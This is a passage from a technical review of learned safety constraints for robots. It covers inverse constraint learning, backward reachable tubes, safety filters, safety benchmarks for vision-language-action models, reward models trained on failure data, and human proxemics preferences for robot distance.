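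Someone would still have to choose the limit. A neural network is likely to assign small costs to harmless states, so a limit of zero would forbid those too. Jang and colleagues, who also turned a learned reward into a cost, set their limit at the highest cost in the demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues did not test their suggestion on a new task.

### What it costs to learn a limit

Learning a limit can take more data than learning a penalty. Yue and colleagues compare upper bounds on the number of samples each needs, and the bound for the limit is larger by a factor of

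1 / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the robot plans. It is about 3 when γ is 0.7, as in the grid tests, 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99. The factor is the square of this quantity, so it is about 11, 100 and 10,000 for those values of γ. A kitchen arm that sends several commands a second would need a γ close to 1 to plan a whole trip, so the factor could be very large.

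The difference arises because a penalty only has to make the expert's behaviour score best. To learn a limit, a method also has to work out which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since a constraint must have ruled those out. That requires good estimates of long-run reward. But both figures are worst-case bounds that include other constants, so the real gap may be smaller. In the grid tests, 25 to 50 rounds were enough for both methods.

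Yue and colleagues prove that a learned limit carries over only for forbidden actions that would have earned extra reward in both the old task and the new one. If the cup task gives the arm no reason to go near the stove, the expert's staying away from it is no evidence of a rule. The learned limit may then fail to keep the arm away from the stove when a later task makes going near it the quickest route. Recordings of several tasks can reduce this problem because different tasks make different shortcuts attractive.

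### When the rule allows some violations

A limit has the greatest advantage over a penalty when the robot may never break the rule. If the rule allows a small average cost, the robot compares the learned cost with that allowance, so the size of the cost matters, as it does with a penalty.

Yue and colleagues give an example in which the limit on expected cost is 0.8 and entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1, so the expert stays out. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well because it is also above 0.8. Then the floor changes, and a robot that heads for the cell reaches it only 90% of the time. Without discounting, which scales all the figures equally, the expected cost under the learned function is now 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is within the limit. The robot therefore heads for the cell and breaks the rule, because the true expected cost is 0.9.

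Even so, a limit that keeps a learned cost within an allowance has one advantage over a penalty, because changing the task reward does not affect whether a given behavior stays within the allowance. In a grid test with a small allowance, Yue and colleagues raised the value of the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The penalty kept the robot safe up to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 onwards, while the limit kept it safe at every value. The limit failed only when the robot's movements changed, and switching to a different robot changes them much more than a slippery floor does.

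### A car near a tree

Suppose a car that cannot steer is heading straight for a tree at 10 m/s. If its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second, it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is still going 10 m/s when it is 9 metres from the tree, the driver can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

For a car that must avoid a tree, control engineers define the failure set as the states in which the car has already hit the tree. The backward reachable tube is larger and contains every state from which the car will hit the tree whatever the driver does. The definition in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) also allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and counts only failures within a set time.

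The failure set depends on the tree, but the tube also depends on the car. If the car's brakes were half as strong, it would need 20 metres to stop from the same speed, so its tube would begin twice as far from the tree.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, ask whether ICL learns the failure set or the backward reachable tube. They first prove that the two cannot be distinguished from safe demonstrations. Imagine one driver who only wants to avoid hitting the tree and another who wants to stay out of the whole tube. The first driver also stays out of the tube, because a car inside it is bound to hit the tree. Since the tube includes the failure set, the second driver never hits the tree. If both drivers have the same goal, they have the same best policies.

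The data therefore fit both sets, and Qadri and colleagues show that an ideal version of ICL picks the tube. It compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state s:

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

Here ρ is the frequency of visits. In the first round the learner has no constraint, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert does the same outside the tube but never enters it. The ratio is therefore finite outside the tube and infinite inside it, so the learned constraint forbids the whole tube.

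The proof assumes a perfect learner and an expert who has some chance of visiting every state from which staying safe is still possible. Real demonstrators miss some of these states, though pooling recordings from many tasks covers more of them.

The factory formula for stopping distance avoids this problem because it has separate terms for the robot's reaction and braking. Suppose the kitchen arm's replacement needs twice the time and distance to stop from the same speed. An engineer can enter the new figures, and the formula's result rises from 0.79 metres to 1.37, before sensor allowances. A learned constraint has no separate braking term for the engineer to update.

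### An agile vehicle and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the prediction by simulating an agile and a sluggish version of a vehicle near a round obstacle of radius 1. The state was the vehicle's position and heading. Both versions had a basic forward speed of 0.6, which the driver could change by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish one, and the same limits applied to turning rate. A disturbance could push the vehicle at up to 0.6 in each of the two directions.

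The agile vehicle can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the disturbance can push it (at most about 0.85). The sluggish vehicle can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into the obstacle when it is nearby and facing it.

For each vehicle, the researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected demonstrations from about 200 tasks with different starts and goals. They then ran multi-task ICL for five rounds without revealing the obstacle. Separately, they calculated each vehicle's true tube with a standard solver. The tube was larger for the sluggish vehicle, and for both vehicles the learned constraint looked much like the true tube. Most errors were in places that few demonstrations had reached.

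For the agile vehicle, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this is why ICL seemed to recover the true failure set in earlier work. Much of that work used agile robots, for which the two sets are hard to tell apart.

### Which direction makes a robot too cautious

Qadri and colleagues worked out from the definitions what should happen when a constraint learned on one vehicle is applied to the other, but they did not test this by running a policy. The example of the cars near the tree shows why the direction of transfer matters.

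The first case applies the constraint from the car with strong brakes to the car with weak brakes. At 10 m/s, the constraint forbids being within 10 metres of the tree. To obey it, the car with weak brakes has to start braking 20 metres away. It would have to do that anyway to avoid the tree, so the constraint makes it no more cautious than necessary.

This works only if the car plans far enough ahead. A simple controller that starts braking at the edge of the forbidden zone would have only 10 metres to stop, and the car would hit the tree at about 7 m/s. An engineer who moves a constraint to a robot that stops more slowly therefore has to retrain the policy or recalculate the safe distance.

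Conversely, the constraint is over-conservative for the car with strong brakes, which can stop in 10 metres but inherits a forbidden zone that begins at 20. In a kitchen, such zones around two chairs might overlap and close a gap that the new robot could pass through safely. Qadri and colleagues note that in some cases no policy will satisfy the transferred constraint.

They also say that transferring a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one leads to over-conservative behaviour. But their own ordering of the sets implies otherwise, because the moderate robot's tube lies inside the sluggish robot's tube. If the sluggish robot can stay out of its own tube, it also stays out of the smaller one, so the borrowed constraint forbids nothing extra. In the example of the two cars, neither has perfect brakes, but the car with weaker brakes loses nothing by borrowing the other's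 constraint.

| Constraint learned on | Robot that uses it | Effect on a policy that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agile | Moderate or sluggish | No needless caution |
| Moderate | Sluggish | No needless caution, contrary to the paper |
| Moderate | Agile | Over-conservative |
| Sluggish | Moderate or agile | Over-conservative, and perhaps impossible to satisfy |

The table assumes that one robot can do everything the other can and more, which is rarely true of real robots. If one brakes better and the other turns faster, each one's tube may include states that the other could escape from. A constraint transferred from either robot to the other could then be too conservative.

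### Separating the rule from the robot

Qadri and colleagues suggest remedying this by learning a constraint on each of several robots and then forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The shared constraint would still include the tree, which is in every robot's tube, but would leave out states from which only the sluggish robots can't avoid hitting it.

They have not tested this. With the two cars, the shared constraint would still begin 10 metres from the tree at 10 m/s, because neither car can stop in a shorter distance. The shared constraint gets close to the true failure set only if, for each state outside that set, at least one robot could have avoided failure. The method would also remove many spurious constraints, since a harmless place would stay forbidden only if every robot's data made it look forbidden. But if one robot's data missed a real hazard, the shared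 constraint would omit that hazard. For a rule about people, an engineer might prefer to review such disagreements by hand.

Another approach, used in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), is to infer distance margins and orientation limits from demonstrations with a model of how the robot responds to commands. For example, if the model already accounts for a car's braking distance, a driver who brakes 10 metres before a tree gives no evidence of a 10-metre margin. The paper also analyses how much errors in perception and in a learned dynamics model can shift the inferred margins. Someone must specify the kind of limit beforehand, such as a minimum distance between two points, whereas a neural network could in principle learn a limit of any shape.

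Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on how the robot moves. An older experiment did something close to this.

### An ant's limit on other bodies

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the few tests of transferring a learned constraint to a different robot body. A simulated four-legged ant was rewarded for moving away from its starting point, but could not go more than 3 units in one direction. The researchers learned this constraint from the ant's demonstrations, then applied it to the same ant with two legs disabled and to a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a large circle.

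With the learned constraint, both robots performed as well as experts and broke no rules. Robots trained with two simpler methods also broke no rules, but they got less reward than robots trained with no constraint, which suggests that these methods forbade too much. One of the methods added a learned term to the reward, as IRL would. That transferred penalty was too strong, whereas the one in the tests by Yue and colleagues was too weak.

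The success does not contradict Qadri and colleagues. The point robot has no legs, so most of the ant's measurements do not apply to it. The researchers therefore relearned the point robot's constraint from the ant's horizontal position alone. A constraint on position must allow or forbid a place at every speed, so it cannot express "too fast to stop". If the ant ever went slowly up to the boundary, the method had evidence that the places next to the boundary were allowed. The learned constraint was probably close to the true boundary, and each new robot could learn for itself when to slow down.

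An engineer could do the same for a kitchen robot by learning constraints from the distance between the arm and a person, and leaving out joint speeds. But a constraint on distance alone cannot represent rules about speed. For example, people may want an arm to move slowly near them even when it could stop in time.

### Using the tube as a safety filter

A constraint that includes stopping distance is inconvenient to transfer but useful on the robot that produced it. A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. The filter has to intervene before it is too late, and the backward reachable tube describes where that point is.

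Engineers can calculate the tube directly if they know the failure set and the dynamics, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of measurements in the state. Qadri and colleagues divided each of their three measurements into 200 values, which gives a grid of 8 million cells. An arm with seven joints has 14 measurements, a position and a speed for each joint, so dividing each into 200 values would give about 10³² cells.

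*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on Qadri and colleagues' result to approximate the tube from demonstrations. It starts with a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety, a model of the dynamics, and demonstrations by an expert who follows the same controller except where safety requires something else. The full method repeats these steps:

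1. Simulate the reference controller from many starting points, and use the current learned constraint to label each state safe or unsafe.
2. Train a network B, called a barrier function, to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.
3. Run the reference controller with B as a filter.
4. Compare the results with the expert's demonstrations, and increase the learned cost of states that only the filtered controller visited.

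At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the reference controller's that satisfies

dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes. If α is 0.5, B may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 2, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.2, and not at all when it is 0. The robot can therefore approach the edge of the safe region but has to slow down as it gets there.

The researchers tested the filter on four simulated systems and compared it with one trained on the true safety labels.

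| System | Collisions, learned labels | Task success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Task success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadcopter | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadcopter, which had the most complicated dynamics. These results come from a faster version that trains B only once, at the end. Retraining B in every round cut the quadcopter's collision rate to 9.3%. With two older methods for learning filters from demonstrations, the quadcopter collided in 66% and 75% of trials.

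A rate of 9.3% is still much too high for a robot near people. The filter was also sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels. Like other ICL methods, this one can wrongly infer a safety rule from a detour made for comfort. In the point robot's map, it also marked unvisited areas far from the obstacle as forbidden.

The filter is specific to one robot. Fitting a heavier arm means training a new filter, and the old demonstrations may no longer show when failure becomes unavoidable.

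### The missing test on two physical robots

Researchers have used learned constraints on physical robots, but only in tests that changed little else. In *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, Hugessen's group used the IRL shortcut to teach a small simulated car to stay in its lane when the task reward was for speed alone. On a large simulated loop, the learned constraint nearly doubled the share of time the car spent in the correct lane. The best policy then drove a physical car through a few turns of a track built to match the simulation. The task was the same as in simulation, and the post does not include a count of how often the physical car left its lane. Cho and colleagues and Jang and colleagues also used learned constraints on a physical Franka arm, but neither group compared different robots.

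Other researchers have moved constraints between physical robots without learning them from demonstrations. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) generates constraints, such as keeping a cup upright, from a description of the task, and considers the robot's shape only during planning. After the researchers replaced one arm's model with that of a Franka FR3, the new arm succeeded in 75% of trials without constraints and 68% with them. It did worse than the first arm mostly because its thicker links could hardly reach through the slim handle of a coffee machine. *Human2Any* (2026) also accounts for the limits of the robot's body only at run time. It transferred skills learned from people to a humanoid, which succeeded in 60% of trials at pouring from a cup and 70% at using a roller.

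These results support keeping the rule and the robot's body in separate parts of the system. However, they measure only whether the robot finished the task, which it can do even after passing too close to someone. Testing on similar arms may also make transfer look easier than it is. In *FeasibleCap* (2026), demonstrations recorded within the limits of a Franka arm worked on a different seven-joint arm in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 8 of 10 for demonstrations recorded within that arm's own limits. By contrast, *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) reports that policies trained by imitation did well on light arms but worse on robots with very different physical properties.

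A more informative test would use two physical robots, one that stops quickly and one that stops slowly. People would guide each robot through several household jobs while someone else was in the room. Engineers would learn a constraint on each robot, install it on the other, and give that robot a job nobody had demonstrated. They would then count how often it came too close to the person and how many jobs it failed to finish. The comparison should include a penalty at its original size, the same function used as a limit, and a written stopping distance recalculated for the new robot.

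Human demonstrators may also not meet the theory's assumptions. Yue and colleagues assume that the task reward is known and that the expert maximises it within the constraint, and their safety guarantee applies only to a hard limit. Qadri and colleagues assume that the expert eventually visits every state from which it is still possible to stay safe. A person who guides an arm around a kitchen a few dozen times will take some clumsy routes and leave most of the room unvisited.

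## Do robots trained on large datasets need an explicit prior?

The five views all assume that somebody has to supply the shared behaviour deliberately. A sceptic would say that enough data makes this unnecessary. People rarely hit anything when they demonstrate a task, so a recording of someone carrying a cup to the table also shows how to get past a chair. A model trained on successful recordings of thousands of tasks should pick up obstacle avoidance and care, without anyone having to choose a penalty weight or remove a spurious constraint. Collisions also tend to make the task fail, so robots that get better at their tasks should get safer too.

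This argument is mainly about vision-language-action models, which take camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and output a short sequence of movements. Developers typically start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. The training error measures how far the model's movements are from the demonstrator's, so an error of 2 centimetres in empty air usually counts as much as one beside somebody's hand.

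Developers can then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every task. General-purpose reward models are meant to supply it by using video of the robot to score its progress on the written instruction. If a reward model has learned from its own data to score careful behavior higher, training on its scores could make the robot more careful.

### A reward model trained on a million recordings

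Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model of this kind on more than a million recordings. The data cover 21 types of robot and include videos of people, simulated tasks and many failed attempts. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and learns by minimising the sum of three errors:

L = L_prog + L_pref + L_succ

L_prog is the error in estimating progress. In a successful recording with T frames, the correct progress value at frame t is t/T, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. L_succ is the error in judging whether the task is finished. L_pref is the error in choosing which of two videos shows the instruction being carried out better.

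The comparisons let the researchers use failed attempts. If a robot gets most of the way to the table, drops the cup and starts again, it is hard to score its progress in each frame, but much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. The researchers also pair recordings of two different tasks, and successful attempts with copies in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

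They tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. One measure was how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best competitor 0.50. A version trained only on progress, without failures, scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. All three versions tracked progress through successful recordings almost equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the difference.

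Using Robometer as the reward raised a physical arm's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of practice. The arm also learned to avoid some of its earlier collisions, which supports the sceptic's point that collisions get in the way of the job. But if an arm brushes against someone's shoulder while delivering a cup, and the recording is in the data as a success, its progress labels are the same as for a careful delivery. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot sense contact forces and that they did not train it to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

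### Does success bring safety?

Three groups have rescored existing robot models with safety violations counted. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, covered the most models. They ran 18 vision-language-action models on four sets of simulated tabletop tasks and nine on 18 kinds of kitchen task, for a total of 24 different models. They left the tasks unchanged and checked each attempt afterwards for eight kinds of violation:

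- contact forces above 200 newtons, checked separately for the arm against furniture, a held object against furniture, and any other contact
- moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres
- tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it
- letting a held object slip by 2 centimetres
- excessive torque in a joint
- the arm hitting itself

A check applies only where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because that requires tilting the bottle.

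On the tabletop, 15 models succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their attempts included a violation. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful attempts included one. The table shows the five kitchen models tested from the same starting conditions.

| Model | Success | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 23.1% | 46% |
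| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 46% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 33.7% | 47% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 37.2% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 46% |

The sceptic is right that better models complete more tasks safely. The best model had nearly twice as many safe successes as the weakest, but also nearly twice as many unsafe ones, because the share of successes with a violation hardly changed. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a good test of scale, since its developers trained it on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

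Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the top two models from a 2025 competition on 20 simulations of longer household jobs, such as rearranging a kitchen or preparing a lunch box. The competition's score is the share of a task's goals met at the end, so a robot can drop a mixer, pick it up and still get full credit for putting it in the cupboard. When the researchers removed credit for a goal if the robot had dropped or mishandled a critical object, or left an object that should be upright tilted by more than 30 degrees, the average score fell from 0.256 to 0.239 for one model and from 0.192 to 0.173 for the other.

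These drops are small, partly because the robots earned little credit to begin with. The better model committed violations involving the objects it was supposed to handle in 17 of the 20 tasks, often during attempts that failed anyway. The second model's score for rearranging the kitchen fell from 0.200 to 0.050. The researchers observe that violations are rare in the demonstrations these models learned from. One likely reason the models commit them anyway is that small errors lead the robot into situations that no demonstrator got into, such as holding a plate by its very edge.

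The third test used robots that follow written directions through a building. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six navigation models on 1,839 routes through simulated homes. A model succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal. They counted a collision whenever an obstacle cut short a forward step. Depending on the model, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful trips included at least one collision, and the model with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successful trips with collisions.

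They also found little evidence that the models anticipated collisions when choosing moves. The scores a model gave its possible next moves predicted collisions poorly and inconsistently, whereas a simple calculation from the depth camera predicted them fairly well for every model. When a collision was likely, a safe alternative with nearly as high a score existed at most 4% of the time.

### Could the tests exaggerate the problem?

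Some of the limits are so strict that they count things few people would mind, such as a robot nudging the salt by 6 millimetres. Fan and colleagues also graded each violation by severity, and the most serious grade generally started at twice the limit. Successes with any violation made up 17.9% of tabletop attempts and 25.1% of kitchen attempts. Successes with a violation in the most serious grade made up 7.1% and 4.5%. Looser limits would therefore make successes with violations much less common, especially in the kitchen, but would not eliminate them. Moderate changes to the limits had little effect on which models ranked as safest.

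Some tasks may be impossible to do without breaking a limit. Every time a model succeeded in moving an object from a drawer to the counter, it broke a limit. In such cases, the problem may be the task or the limit.

Simulated contact forces are also unreliable. On the tabletop, the force typically exceeded the limit for a single control step, which could be partly an artefact of how the simulator calculates impacts. Displaced or tilted objects typically stayed that way for dozens of steps, so this artefact does not explain them. In a small check on a physical arm, where the researchers judged two kinds of violation from video, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

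In the navigation test, the simulator's main distortion made the models look better. By default, a robot that hits a wall can slide along it and carry on. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and between 17.6% and 48.4% of the remaining successes included a collision. They counted a light graze as a collision, the same as a crash, so the collision figures don't measure how much harm the robots do.

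A larger gap in the evidence is that the manipulation scenes Fan and colleagues used contained no people, and the navigation test had no moving people to avoid. A model that is careless with salt shakers could in principle still be careful with people's hands, but nobody has shown this.

### What successful recordings leave out

If a reward model is trained only on successes, its data give no basis for separating progress from good conduct, because the two always occur together. The arc around the chair has the same ambiguity. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that developers should therefore collect and share recordings of robots behaving badly.

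They tested three recent reward models on videos of real robots that human evaluators had already scored, and measured how often each model preferred the same attempt as the evaluator. The models agreed with the evaluators 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving it high rewards.

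The researchers then gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of failure before it judged new videos. Written descriptions of what tends to go wrong made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On tool use and pouring, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the researchers also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. The examples came from the same tasks as the videos the model was judging, so the experiment doesn't show that examples from one task, such as a lid hitting a bowl, would help the model judge another, such as one with a cup and a laptop.

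One objection they consider is that reward models need touch and sound, not more data. They reply that the human evaluators judged correctly without feeling the forces either. Another is that a reward model could output its own uncertainty instead, but they reply that it is very hard to estimate how often a model rewards bad behaviour when the data contain no examples of it. A third is that engineers should write checkable rules, as Fan and colleagues did. They accept that such rules could complement learned rewards but doubt that rules alone can cover an open-ended world.

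Most of the data the researchers want already exists, because robots fail constantly during testing and normal use, but developers usually discard the recordings or keep them private. The researchers ask companies and laboratories to release them in a common format and to generate more failures with simulators and video models. They don't think anyone has to provoke dangerous behaviour, although they can imagine doing so in controlled tests.

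The kind of bad behaviour in the training data matters as well as the amount. Most of Robometer's failure comparisons teach it that finishing a task is better than not finishing. To learn to act safely, a model needs pairs in which both attempts finish but only one is safe. Fan and colleagues built 607 such pairs from one model's own tabletop attempts and trained it to prefer the safe ones. The share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. These few hundred comparisons made the model safer than its original demonstrations had.

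### Can vision-language models see a collision?

The sceptic might reply that vision-language models have already seen many accidents on the web. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested whether that is enough for the models to recognise a robot's collisions. They simulated a robot and a person sharing a home and showed short clips to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. One task was to classify the robot as safe, touching an object or touching the person, and the other was to predict a collision up to about a second ahead.

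The researchers scored answers with a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over the three categories. The best scores were 56% for current collisions and 51% for warnings. A human expert who saw the clips from all the camera angles scored 74% and 75%. On average, the models recognised 39% of collisions with people and 21% of those with furniture and other surroundings. Adding depth images did not reliably help. Many errors came from failing to connect the scene with the robot's body. For example, a model might describe the wall correctly but miss that the robot was against it.

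On real recordings of a robot moving among people, GPT-5.5 did no better than chance at telling safe moments from near-collisions, so simulation does not seem to be the cause. It raised an alarm in 10 of 12 cases where the robot came close but stayed safe. Newer models may do better, though Gemini Robotics ER 2 improved at detecting people nearby, which is easier than judging contact. For now, these results are a reason not to rely on such a model as the only judge of whether a robot has touched someone.

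### Adding constraints after the main training

Developers could also train a large model on successful behaviour first and add safety afterwards. They could then no longer claim that data alone is enough, but they would keep most of the benefit of scale. SafeVLA, an early method, adds safety by applying a Lagrangian multiplier to the safety cost.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would see after each movement. The robot can make mistakes in imagined video instead of on real objects. One network estimates task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the chance that each movement will touch an obstacle. The second network learned from 1,500 simulated attempts for each set of tasks, half of which involved collisions.

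The experiments also tested the sceptic's claim directly, because every method started from the same model, trained only on collision-free demonstrations. The table shows average results on simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target.

| Training after imitation | Success | Success without a collision | Share of successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| Task reward only, in the simulator | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
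| Task reward only, in a learned video model | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

As in the kitchen comparison, training on the task reward alone made the robot more successful but did not change the share of successes that involved a collision. Both methods with a constraint reduced that share by about a third. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions the robot had not seen in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA each succeeded without a collision in about 50% of attempts, compared with 43% for imitation alone. On five tasks with physical Franka arms, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts without a collision, more than any competing method, though there were few trials.

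Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that a single weight on safety makes the robot timid where there is no danger and still lets it break the rule sometimes. Their method instead estimates how bad things will get from each state if the robot acts as safely as it can:

V(s) = max over π: min over t: ℓ(s_t)

Here ℓ is a safety margin, negative during a violation, and π is any policy the robot could follow from state s. The version used in practice also discounts later steps. If V is negative, even the best policy leads to a violation, so s lies inside the backward reachable tube. Training uses only the task reward where a learned estimate of V is well above zero. Elsewhere, it drops the task reward and pushes the robot back towards safety.

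Tayal and Nambi's method reached the goal without a violation more often than SafeVLA, by an average of 13 percentage points across five simulated environments. Safety cost fell by 21% to 74%. The paper reports an average reduction of 57%, but its results for the five environments average about 47%. Switching between the two goals accounted for much of the improvement. When Tayal and Nambi instead used the same safety estimate as an ordinary penalty in one environment, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation fell from 54% to 33%. The full method's rates were still only 32% to 68%, and Tayal and Nambi have not tried it on a physical robot.

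Engineers can also add a limit at run time without changing the trained model. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle or the robot has already got stuck there. When robots could not slide along obstacles, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the steps that caused collisions and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, because the robots stopped pushing against walls. But a limit added after training can also be over-conservative. In the SafeDojo comparison, a different filter cut task success from 52% to 32%.

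In all these methods, somebody still has to decide what counts as unsafe. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, but they wrote the questions and set their weights by hand. The hazards in both sets of training experiments were obstacles and objects, not people. ShieldVLA also needs the robot to come close to danger often enough to learn where the danger begins, which would be much harder to arrange with people than with simulated obstacles.

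## Do people want the same distances and rules in every task?

A shared constraint only makes sense if people want the same thing in every task. The main example so far has been keeping a safe distance from people, but a robot that hands someone a cup has to come within their reach, and one that lifts a patient has to touch them.

"Safe distance" also covers two requirements, physical safety and comfort. Physical safety means the robot can stop before it hits anyone. The factory formula calculates the distance needed for this using speeds and stopping ability, so people's tastes do not affect it. Comfort means people don't feel crowded or threatened, and it depends on the person and the situation. A robot can provide one without the other. Someone may be happy to stand beside an arm that is moving too fast to stop in time, but dislike an arm that reliably stops a few centimetres from their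 face. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots move among people, also lists comfort separately, as "perceived safety", but warns that neglecting it can lead to physical accidents.

### How close people let robots come

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another. The anthropologist Edward Hall founded the field in the 1960s and described four zones around a person: intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). Hall thought that people vary their distance, and *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* explains that the choice depends on how well they know each other, how they feel and what they are doing.

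*Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann et al., 2025) measured preferred distances in a situation close to the kitchen example. A robot arm on a ceiling rail brought objects to 48 people in a laboratory with a working kitchen. Participants imagined they had asked for the object, set the arm's speed and stopping distance with two sliders, and repeated the approach until they were comfortable. A distance of zero would have put the gripper roughly at their breastbone.

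The researchers already had ratings, from 0 to 100, of how dangerous people consider each object when a robot handles it. Writing p for this rating, they fitted two straight lines:

distance in cm = 15.2 + 0.144p

speed in cm/s = 73.3 − 0.105p

| Object | Danger rating | Stopping distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 7.4 | 16 cm | 73 cm/s |
| Coffee cup | 34.7 | 20 cm | 70 cm/s |
| Chef's knife | 70.8 | 25 cm | 66 cm/s |

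People wanted the arm to stop further away and approach more slowly when it held a knife, but they still let the knife come well inside Hall's intimate zone. All three distances are less than a third of the 0.91 metres that the kitchen arm needs to allow for stopping and sensor error. The participants were standing still, watching the arm and expecting it, so their choices don't show that the same distance would be acceptable to someone chopping onions. They also pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the object. Many chose speeds near the top of the permitted range, so they might have accepted a faster arm. They kept an empty gripper slightly further away than a harmless object, perhaps because, as several remarked, the open gripper "looks a bit like it's going to choke you".

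People want more room when a robot is only passing. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot called Pepper drove past them at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance, from centre to centre, varied between 50 and 130 cm. Average comfort on a 7-point scale was 4.12 at 50 cm and peaked at 6.65 at 110 cm, with no significant gain from one step to the next after 90 cm. The researchers described the results with the curve

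C(d) = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

where d is the distance in centimetres and a larger σ means that people need more room to feel equally comfortable. In the first half of the session, the distance grew from trial to trial, and σ was about 34. In the second half it shrank, and σ was about 44. To reach a comfort rating of 6, the robot therefore had to pass at about 69 cm in the first half and 90 cm in the second. Everybody did the halves in the same order, so the cause could be the direction of change or simply the time spent in the experiment. Either way, the same people preferred different distances within half an hour.

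These figures also depend on where the researchers measured from. Neggers and colleagues calculate that 80 cm between centres leaves only about 36 cm between the robot's side and the person's. Arms can reduce the gap further. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid approaches seated people with its hand up to 45 cm in front of its torso, so when the torso is 1 metre away, the hand may be only 55 cm away. Distance rules should therefore apply to the nearest part of the robot, including anything it is carrying.

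Preferences can vary more between people than between tasks. *Come Closer* (2023) reports comfortable distances from 0.23 to 2.08 metres for a single reception robot. However, the researchers gave the robot different personalities in different trials, which may account for some of the range.

### Direction, experience, age and culture

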